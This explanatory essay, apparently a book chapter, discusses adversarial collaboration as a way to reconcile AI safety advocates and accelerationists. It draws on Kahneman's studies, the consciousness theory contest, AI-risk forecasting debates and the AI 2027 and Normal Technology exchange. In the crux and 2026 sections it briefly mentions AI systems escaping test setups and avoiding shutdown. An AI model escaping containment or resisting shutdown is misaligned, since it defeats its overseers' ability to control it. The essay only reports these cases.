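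The organisers can also find out whether the talks change anything, which nobody did in Boston or Berkeley. If six leaders from each camp agree to take part, a lottery could pick three from each camp to start in January, and the other six would start in July. Coders who don't know who is in which group would mark insults and baseless accusations in everyone's public posts from before January and from the following six months. There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, so the two camps' lotteries have 20 × 20 = 400 possible results. If the talks had no effect, there would be at most a 1 in 400 chance that all six early starters improved more than all six who were still waiting. A less clear-cut result from only twelve people wouldn't prove much either way, but it would still be better evidence than participants' favourable recollections.

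## Set up an adversarial collaboration

Leaders who learn to talk civilly will still disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much safety rules cost. They could investigate some of these questions through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on what evidence would count for each side, then design and publish a joint study. Participants don't have to give up their positions to take part, but they risk being wrong in public. The method developed in psychology, and researchers have already tried it on AI risk.

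### Kahneman's answer to "angry science"

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, offered the method as an alternative to what he called "angry science", in which one researcher publishes a critique, the target replies, and the critic writes a rejoinder. Critics usually attack a caricature of the other view at its weakest point, and hardly anyone concedes anything. Kahneman hated this so much that he stopped answering hostile papers.

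*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) was an adversarial collaboration on a famous puzzle. The puzzle describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

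Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fits a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig suspected some of them misread "and", which can include people who are only one or the other, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", and predicted the mistake would disappear. Kahneman predicted it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, whom both men trusted, collected the data. Each group of students saw one description and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it. A higher average for the combined description than for "bank tellers" alone would show the mistake.

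| Experiment | What else students judged about Linda | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | Nothing | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five other categories, which they ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had foreseen that the other categories would matter so much. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguous "and" was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override the stereotype. Each wrote his own interpretation of the rest. Other researchers repeated the study in 2021. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* records mixed results and no support for Hertwig's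 explanation.

Kahneman remembered the work as sometimes quite unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other. But they ended with mutual respect and stayed on cordial terms. According to an *Erratum* (2001), the psychologist Edwin Locke pointed out that he and two opponents had already done something similar.

### How to run one

The 2001 paper includes eight suggestions for running an adversarial collaboration. The version below adapts them to a dispute described earlier, in which accelerationists such as Garry Tan say small companies can't afford to comply with safety rules. Suppose a safety advocate answers that a rule requiring outside testing before release would cost these companies little.

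1. **Choose the parties.** Two people from each camp are enough. They should have defended their view in public, so that their side will care about the result. They also have to be willing to accept a draw, as Kahneman told Big Think.
2. **Appoint an arbiter both sides trust.** The arbiter keeps the notes, controls the data and settles disagreements over details. Kahneman found that a lot of note-taking is necessary, because people later argue about what they predicted.
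3. **Restate each view until its holder accepts it.** The accelerationist writes out the safety advocate's argument and keeps revising until she agrees that it is hers, then they swap. This gets rid of the caricature. It may also show that he worries less about testers' fees than about delay.
4. **Agree on a test.** Each camp nominates 20 startups. A lottery picks half of the 40 to put their next release through outside testing under the draft rule, while the rest release as usual. The arbiter records how long each release takes. Startups that hate the rule have a reason to dawdle, so the arbiter should pay a bonus for finishing early.
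5. **Write down what each outcome would mean.** Everyone names a result that would change their mind at least a little, and says in advance how they would explain a result they don't like.
6. **Allow another round.** The 2001 protocol tells participants to accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side then gets one more experiment, as Hertwig and Kahneman did.
7. **Publish jointly, with separate comments.** The arbiter reports the results and the points of agreement. Each side then gives its own reading, at a length fixed in advance.

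The fifth step is the one people most want to skip. For the startup test, the written commitments might look like this. **The thresholds are invented.**

| Average delay from the rule | What the accelerationists agree to write | What the safety advocates agree to write |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 weeks | Delay is not a good argument against this rule | The rule is workable as drafted |
| 2 to 6 weeks | A simpler rule might be tolerable | The rule needs simplifying before it covers small companies |
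| Over 6 weeks | The rule would badly hurt small companies | Small companies need an exemption |

If release times have a standard deviation of three weeks, 20 startups in each group give a margin of error of about two weeks. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-week delay from a six-week one, but not a two-week delay from a three-week one. Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether outside testing is worth the wait, because that also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delayed product matters.

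Opponents can also write a joint article, which takes less work than running an experiment. Two former friends published an aggressive comment on Kahneman's work, and he drafted a snide reply. The day before his reply was due, he proposed that they write one article together instead, starting with what they agreed on and then setting out their conflicting views. They ended on civil terms. Rival AI forecasters have since written a joint article too.

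### Using AI to draft the test

Restating arguments and designing fair tests takes a lot of time, and language models can do some of the work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes one such collaboration. People overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do so more when those faces also belong to a minority in their own community. Language models extracted and organised each side's claims from the published exchange, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments.

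People did overestimate more when the minority on the screen was also a minority where they lived. After both sides saw the data, their confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together, which is more than Kahneman came to expect from this method. The team didn't compare the process with one that used no AI, so the models may have contributed little to this result.

The paper suggests that an AI tool can make a process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. This is harder when the dispute is about AI, because each camp distrusts some of the companies that make the models. The camps could each choose a model, have the two models draft restatements separately, and publish the prompts and outputs. People should still decide whether a restatement is fair, and the person whose view it is should have the last word.

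### A joint answer and a split decision

The dispute over income and happiness is the best example of the method working. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising once people earn about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the mediator, and published a joint paper in 2023. They found that happiness levels off at around $100,000 for the least happy fifth of people and keeps rising for everyone else.

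Each had made a mistake that the other's result exposed. Happy people could easily get the top score on Kahneman's questions, so the questions mostly measured unhappiness. Killingsworth's averages hid the plateau among unhappy people. The collaboration was easier because the question was narrow and one dataset could answer it, which is true of few arguments between the AI camps.

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) examined whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. Some of the team had published work concluding that they are, some thought both sides equally rigid, and others thought people at both political extremes were more rigid. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and discarded any that at least one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their minds when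 they see evidence.

They then tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that favoured neither side, such as the claims that the economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, 6,181 Americans rated how accurate such statements were, read supporting evidence and rated them again. A moderator with no first-authored work on any side analysed the data.

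Conservatives and extremists both updated slightly less. On a scale from -100 to 100, updating fell by about 1 point or less for each standard deviation towards conservatism, and by 1 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation towards either extreme. The team agreed on these numbers and that the differences were too small to have much practical use, but they couldn't agree on which theory the results supported. Those who believe conservatives are more rigid can point out that the effects mostly ran in the direction they predicted, while believers in symmetry can reply that the effects were close to zero.

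The team had deliberately not decided in advance how big a difference would matter, so this outcome was always likely. The collaboration still did some good, because anyone who calls the other side pig-headed now has to account for a number that both sides helped produce. But two hostile camps need to write down the threshold before they start, or each will claim that a 1-point difference proves it right.

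### The consciousness contest

One of the most elaborate adversarial collaborations so far tested two theories of consciousness and set off a bitter quarrel in the field. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a leading role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network acts on itself and arises mostly in the back of the brain.

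The project began at a workshop in Seattle in March 2018, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports the results. The leading proponents of both theories agreed to the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in some epilepsy patients, implanted electrodes.

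| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what someone sees? | The front, necessarily | The back, with nothing to gain from adding the front | Both areas told faces from objects. Only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays on screen? | A short burst in the front when it appears and another when it goes | Activity in the back for as long as it lasts | Some activity in the back lasted, but not the information about which way a face was turned. The front responded when the image appeared and not when it went |
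| Which areas work in step? | The front and the visual areas, briefly | Areas within the back, for as long as the image lasts | The planned measure supported neither. An exploratory one found the brief links and no lasting ones |

The results challenged both theories. The worst problem for the workspace theory was the missing second burst, and the worst for integrated information theory was the missing lasting links. Both sides had explanations, as Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) recounts. Melanie Boly, who defended integrated information theory, said the researchers might not have sampled enough of the relevant area. She had a point, since that analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas and 472 in the front. Stanislas Dehaene, who defended the workspace theory, suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the image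 disappeared. Kahneman had warned the project's leaders to expect such explanations, saying that when adversaries see an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points".

The result was an ordinary scientific draw. But the organisers had announced it in June 2023, nearly two years before the paper came out, at a New York event with rock music, a rap about consciousness and a red and green scoreboard. The scoreboard showed more green for integrated information theory, and the audience reacted as though it had won. Boly said onstage that the results corroborated the theory's overall claim, while the project's leaders insisted that nobody had won.

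In September, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Hakwan Lau, who helped write it, told Scientific American in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that the theory got far more popular media attention than it merited. Some of his co-authors also thought the theory's core claims were untestable. Another signatory complained in PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter* about how some of the theory's proponents kept presenting it to the press.

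The philosopher David Chalmers, who had helped plan the study, compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", ScienceAlert reported. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reviewed the study's coverage and argued that it hadn't exaggerated the evidence for the theory, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023). He feared that infighting would make the whole subject disreputable again. Gomez-Marin and Seth tried to draw positive lessons from the clash in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025), but in June 2025 Snyder, Cheng and colleagues were still arguing in *Nature* that all theories must face critical evaluation (*Adversarial collaborations*, 2025).

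The study was careful and ended in a draw, but its scoreboard provided a good occasion for the letter. The resentment was older than the study and might have led to a letter anyway. The scoreboard made three complicated comparisons look like a football result, and reporters covered the study as a contest between two theories in a field with more than 20 serious ones.

The scoring was also open to complaint. Each theory's supporters had agreed on what counted as passing each test, but nobody had agreed on how to combine the results. Dehaene said the tests were easier for his rivals because none of them tested the mathematics at the heart of their theory. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains that a later consciousness consortium has fixed in advance a statistical method for combining its results.

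Some of the angriest people weren't part of the test. Lau represented another theory at the Seattle workshop, but the group couldn't find predictions that separated it from the workspace theory, so they left it for a different collaboration. His stated reasons for the letter were about publicity, and those may have been his only reasons. Still, someone whose theory was left out of a test has less reason to protect the test's reputation.

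Almost all of this could happen to the AI camps, and faster. Someone would post a scoreboard on X within minutes, and a White House account might declare a winner. The parties should publish the results and all the comments on the same day, without an event or an overall score. Before the study starts, they should show the plan to AI ethics researchers, sceptics and the more extreme members of both camps, and publish their objections. According to ARC-COGITATE's history of the project, it took seven years to get from the workshop to publication. Even a one-year test of an AI model would probably end after most people had stopped using the model.

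### Whether it makes people less hostile

Kahneman said that in all his collaborations, the adversaries ended up on friendlier terms than they began. That is encouraging, but he was describing his own experience with a few academics, some of whom were already his friends. The published accounts of the income, rigidity and consciousness studies mostly cover what the adversaries concluded, and contain little about whether they liked or trusted each other more afterwards. The evidence that adversarial collaboration reduces hostility is therefore weaker than the evidence for a ten-minute chatbot conversation.

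The consciousness researchers do seem to have kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride et al., 2026) describes tests on monkeys and mice planned by a team that includes supporters of both theories. So relations held up among participants but soured in the wider field. Mousa's footballers and the guests at The Curve showed a similar pattern.

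Organisers could measure the effect on onlookers fairly cheaply by giving the joint paper to half of a group of safety advocates and accelerationists, and giving the other half two separate articles in which the collaborators attack each other. Everyone would rate the other camp before and after reading. Under the assumptions of the workshop example, about 120 readers in each half would be enough to detect a difference of 5.4 points. The readers should also say whether they would rely on a safety test run by the other camp, since trust in shared facts is what this method is best placed to improve.

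An adversarial collaboration is unlikely to change its participants' minds. Kahneman thought people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters, and that the benefit comes from influencing everyone else. His example was behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues, such as words about old age, change how people act. When other researchers failed to replicate its most famous results, its proponents never conceded, but graduate students noticed and stopped betting their careers on it. For AI, the equivalent audience would be engineers and congressional staff who haven't picked a side.

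The method also produces harder tests. Ceci and colleagues, whom the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes with approval, argue that each side's strong motive to test the other's predictions should give people more confidence in the conclusions. But it can't replace open criticism. Kahneman called controversy "a waste of effort", and Unsafe Science's *Adversarial Collaborations* strongly objects. The objection is fair. If an AI company publishes a misleading safety report, or a campaign group invents a statistic, someone should say so at once, without waiting for those responsible to agree on a protocol.

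### Signs that a collaboration is failing

Arbiters can usually see trouble before any data arrive. They should watch for these signs:

- **The two sides are answering different questions.** The psychologist Olivia Carter thought the two consciousness theories were about different things. An accelerationist who means today's chatbots and a safety advocate who means superintelligence can agree on a test that tells neither of them anything.
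- **Somebody can't name a result that would bother them.** They may still be a good critic of the plan, but they shouldn't be one of the parties.
- **Restating the other side's view has turned into a negotiation over insults.** If a month of drafts hasn't produced a summary that both sides accept, private talks are a better place to start.
- **A party wants to see the data early or run the analysis.** Kahneman heard that some of the consciousness theorists found it disconcerting to give up control. Feeling that way is normal, but the arbiter should refuse.
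- **Colleagues want their representative to pull out.** Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, a leading admirer of expert intuition, and both had to overcome objections from their own "tribes". They finished as warm friends, but a campaigner with a board and donors may not last that long.
- **Deadlines slip.** The 2001 protocol warns that delay breeds discord, and in AI it also makes the question stale.
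- **People start planning the announcement as a victory.** The arbiter should agree the headline with both sides before anyone knows the result.

If one party quits, the 2001 protocol lets the arbiter publish with the remaining party and explain in the paper what happened. Everyone should agree to this rule at the start, since it makes quitting over an unwelcome result much less attractive.

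## What the adversarial collaborations on AI found

Researchers have tried adversarial collaboration on AI at least twice. In 2023 forecasters who disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI spent eight weeks looking for evidence that would bring them closer together, but their views hardly changed. In 2025 two teams that had published rival accounts of AI's future wrote a joint article and found more to agree on than they had expected. No accelerationist took part in either project, which limits what the two camps can learn from them.

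### Eight weeks of arguing about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion persuaded hardly anyone. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never been properly exposed to the arguments for worrying about AI.

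The institute ran a second project in April and May 2023, partly to check this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which set 11 "sceptics" against 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

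Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

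| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved overall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the sceptics were responsible for little of this change. Three of the six said they were reacting to how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three had lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited anything like a counterargument, which was about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

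Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the project. Its staff suggested the first concerned participants and helped choose the sceptics' reading, which included a series of essays by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Page Hedley, who features in Wang's account of the campaign for a slowdown, helped with the data analysis and editing. An accelerationist would easily find these connections, but the result didn't favour the funder. The sceptics did the reading and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, yet their median still ended at 0.12%.

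The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. They also picked people who seemed collaborative, and moderators still had to step in a few times when the discussion turned combative. More hostile participants would presumably have needed more moderation.

### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found little support for the one Alexander favoured, that the two groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in surveys afterwards. Field's survey found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research, but it didn't show whether reading would change their minds. Rosenberg's project was a small test of that idea, and the reading changed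 participants' views very little.

**Different expectations about the next few years** also explained little of the disagreement. Organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, all meant to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments for danger but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years went by without one.

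Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned cared most about progress on alignment, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term effect on the economy and many of the capability milestones that people argue about online were weak cruxes for both groups, so a safety advocate probably won't change a sceptic's mind by sending the latest test scores.

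Participants in both groups said that their forecasts would change a lot if their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because when people whose reasoning you trust change their view, they have probably learned something. But if members of a camp stay quiet about their doubts for fear of looking disloyal, the rest of the camp loses one of the signals they say they would follow.

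**Expectations about the distant future** explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median was 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Those figures are close compared with 0.12% and 20%. The groups differed mostly on timing. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. Some readers found that question hard to interpret because it was unclear whether willingly following the advice of trustworthy machines would count as displacement.

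Several sceptics disliked the label. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". On that view, the two groups could be allies on policy even though their forecasts differ by two orders of magnitude.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a cleverer species, humans, arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied argued mostly about causes and forecasts, and such arguments may be hard to settle partly because the two sides disagree about how much to trust a long causal argument.

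Participants in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs, though still not much. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What a crux is worth

The institute wanted to measure how good each crux was, and the calculation shows why eight weeks of searching produced so little. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux for each group with the figures in the first four rows below. The concerned participant's crux is good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, and the sceptic's is bad news.

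| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, as forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Uncertainty now, in bits | 0.811 | 0.081 |
| Average uncertainty once the answer is known | 0.769 | 0.073 |
| Share of the uncertainty removed | About 5% | About 9% |

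The first thing to check is that the forecasts are consistent. Today's forecast should equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. For the concerned participant,

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

If the average had been 22%, the participant would have expected to become less worried and should already have lowered the forecast.

The next step is to measure uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is

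H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when the probability of an AI catastrophe is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. At 25% it is 0.811 bits. If the crux event happens, the risk falls to 6.2% and the entropy to 0.335. If it doesn't, the risk rises to 29.7%, which is nearer to 50%, so the entropy rises to 0.878. The event has a 20% chance of happening, so the average entropy is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. The crux therefore removes 0.042 bits on average, about 5% of the 0.811 that learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove.

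The figure is only five per cent, even though the question might cut someone's risk forecast by three quarters, because the answer that would do so has a one-in-five chance of coming up. The other four times, the forecast hardly moves. At least half the participants in each group had a crux of roughly this quality or better.

Closing the gap between two people is harder still. In the median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the forecasts were 22.7 points apart. Learning the answer to the METR question, the best shared crux anyone found, would narrow that gap by 1.22 points on average, or about 5%.

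An example with invented figures shows why. A concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both think there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find these dangerous capabilities by 2030. If evaluators find them, the concerned person rises to 45% and the sceptic to 3%. If not, they fall to 20% and 0.5%. The gap therefore has a 20% chance of becoming 42 points and an 80% chance of becoming 19.5 points, so the average is still 24 points.

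This happens because each person's forecast already averages over the possible answers, so if the two agree on how likely the event is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer. The gap shrinks on average only to the extent that they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the concerned person thinks the event is 60% likely, and would go to 30% if it happened and 17.5% if it didn't, while the sceptic's numbers are the same as before. The gap is then 27 points if the event happens and 17 if it doesn't. If the chance of the event is 40%, halfway between their two estimates, the average gap is 21 points, so it closes by 3.

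The most useful crux is an event that one side expects and the other doesn't. The two groups had few such events to choose from, since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction. The institute says that if a single question could settle so large a disagreement, these people would already disagree less.

This suggests starting a similar project with accelerationists by asking each side for predictions it expects the other to reject, and leaving questions about the end of the century until later. Accelerationists and safety advocates may well disagree about near-term events, such as whether a testing rule will drive startups abroad. If they do, finding a crux could help them more than it helped the forecasters.

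### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two works published within a fortnight of each other in April 2025 became the standard opposing pictures of AI's future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Scott Alexander, who had criticised the tournament, wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take that long to adapt. They were disputing the general belief in a coming superintelligence, not the *AI 2027* scenario.

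At first the two sides mostly talked past each other. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identified self-improving AI as the key disagreement and criticized the other side for treating it as a minor issue. In September 2025, in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their view didn't depend on it, because the obstacles that matter lie outside the laboratory and an AI can't remove them by improving itself. They also argued that a middle ground was surprisingly hard to find because each view is a set of assumptions that support one another, so mixing the two risks contradiction. For the same reason, they thought that if their own view was wrong, it was probably entirely wrong.

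The participants found one format that worked, which was moderated conversations that they could edit before publication. They had taken part in eight to ten of these over the previous year and thought them more productive than trading rebuttals. People asked stupid questions more freely when the questions were not going to be published.

They were already working on a joint statement by then. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, had talked to both sides at The Curve and elsewhere, and he wrote a first draft that the others revised until it represented their views. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which set out eleven points of agreement. "Strong AGI" in the article means AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people.

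| Subject | What both sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI | AI is a normal technology, and automating part of AI research speeds up the whole only modestly | How soon that period ends |
| Arrival of strong AGI | Probably not before 2029, and if it came within a decade nothing would be normal | Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it any time soon |
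| Test scores | AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How well high scores predict useful work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether the fix takes five to ten years or much longer |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other controls would hold against AI far cleverer than people |
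| Self-improving AI | A secret "intelligence explosion" would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion at all |
| Policy | Required transparency, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government, wider use of AI, and no AI in charge of critical systems | Anything more drastic |

The two sides listed points on which they already agreed, rather than moving towards the middle ground that Narayanan and Kapoor had called hard to find. Five of the eleven points are predictions, and the other six concern alignment and policy. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and to their surprise they found none. The forecasters had had the same difficulty. When people expect much the same next few years, they can do very little to test their disagreements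 until those years are over.

Only one of the two AI camps took part in the article, though it can be tempting as a model for peace between them. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland belong to the safety camp. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics about superintelligence, not accelerationists. Their essay rejects both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, and they want society to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and respond to harms as they appear. Everyone who signed the article supported mandatory transparency and audits, which is roughly the point where many accelerationists start to disagree.

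The eleven points could still be useful as a questionnaire. An organiser could give them to Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, and ask which they would sign and how the rest would have to be reworded before they signed. They would readily accept the point about the wider use of AI, and perhaps the one about keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. The organiser would learn more from their edits to the point about audits than from another debate.

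### What 2026 did to the predictions

The clearest misses came from the 2022 tournament, where experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters predicted 2035. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, dates the first gold to July 2025. Both groups expected it too late, but the experts, who were more worried about AI, were closer. That is some evidence in their favour, but one question about a mathematics contest isn't enough to judge their forecasts for 2100.

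The best shared crux doesn't look settled either. The escapes from test setups that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 are real demonstrations, which the sceptics had asked for. But the crux also requires an AI to copy itself, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that meeting one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers. The institute doesn't appear to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants since. It would be worth asking all of them again, not only the sceptics. Some participants lowered their forecasts in 2023 because governments were taking AI seriously, and they may have changed their minds now that the president calls the danger a hoax and three chief executives want to slow down.

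The *AI 2027* side has changed its dates repeatedly. The article recorded that its authors' forecasts had moved later during 2025. They moved earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They moved slightly earlier again in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones below differ, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

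| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2030 |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Even odds before 2029 |
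| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The big change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that even under their most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They looked for what was wrong with the model. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

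That forecast is hard to square with the joint article, in which they had agreed, "only barely", that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. METR's estimate is also hard to reconcile with their agreement that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only modestly. They had also all expected that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. Someone could defend the prediction by pointing to Alpoge's role, but it no longer looks safe. The forecast about benchmarks is doing better. In April 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote, in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, that models had begun to saturate most major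 benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn their thesis. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that it holds "unless and until" something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and that he wasn't worried about that. He argued that self-improvement wouldn't lead automatically to superintelligence. Curing cancer, for example, needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, and a laboratory breakthrough in AI wouldn't remove that wait. In a September post, he wrote that Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does didn't imply an intelligence explosion, since companies that let AI write nearly all their code still need human engineers. Both statements came before METR's report.

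His emphasis has still shifted. In 2025 self-improvement wasn't a crux for him, although he and Kapoor admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By September 2026 he said it would be better to regulate a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, than to limit computing power. Lifland's group wants a pause before companies reach that point. Over the year, the two sides have moved closer on policy for the issue they disagree about most, even though their forecasts have diverged.

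Critics press Narayanan and Kapoor on whether anything could prove them wrong. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because it concerns how fast society changes and not how fast AI improves. This position is consistent but hard to test with news from AI labs. They did make two predictions that events could refute, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The essay *ai is not normal technology* (2026) singles out those two predictions as vulnerable, but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

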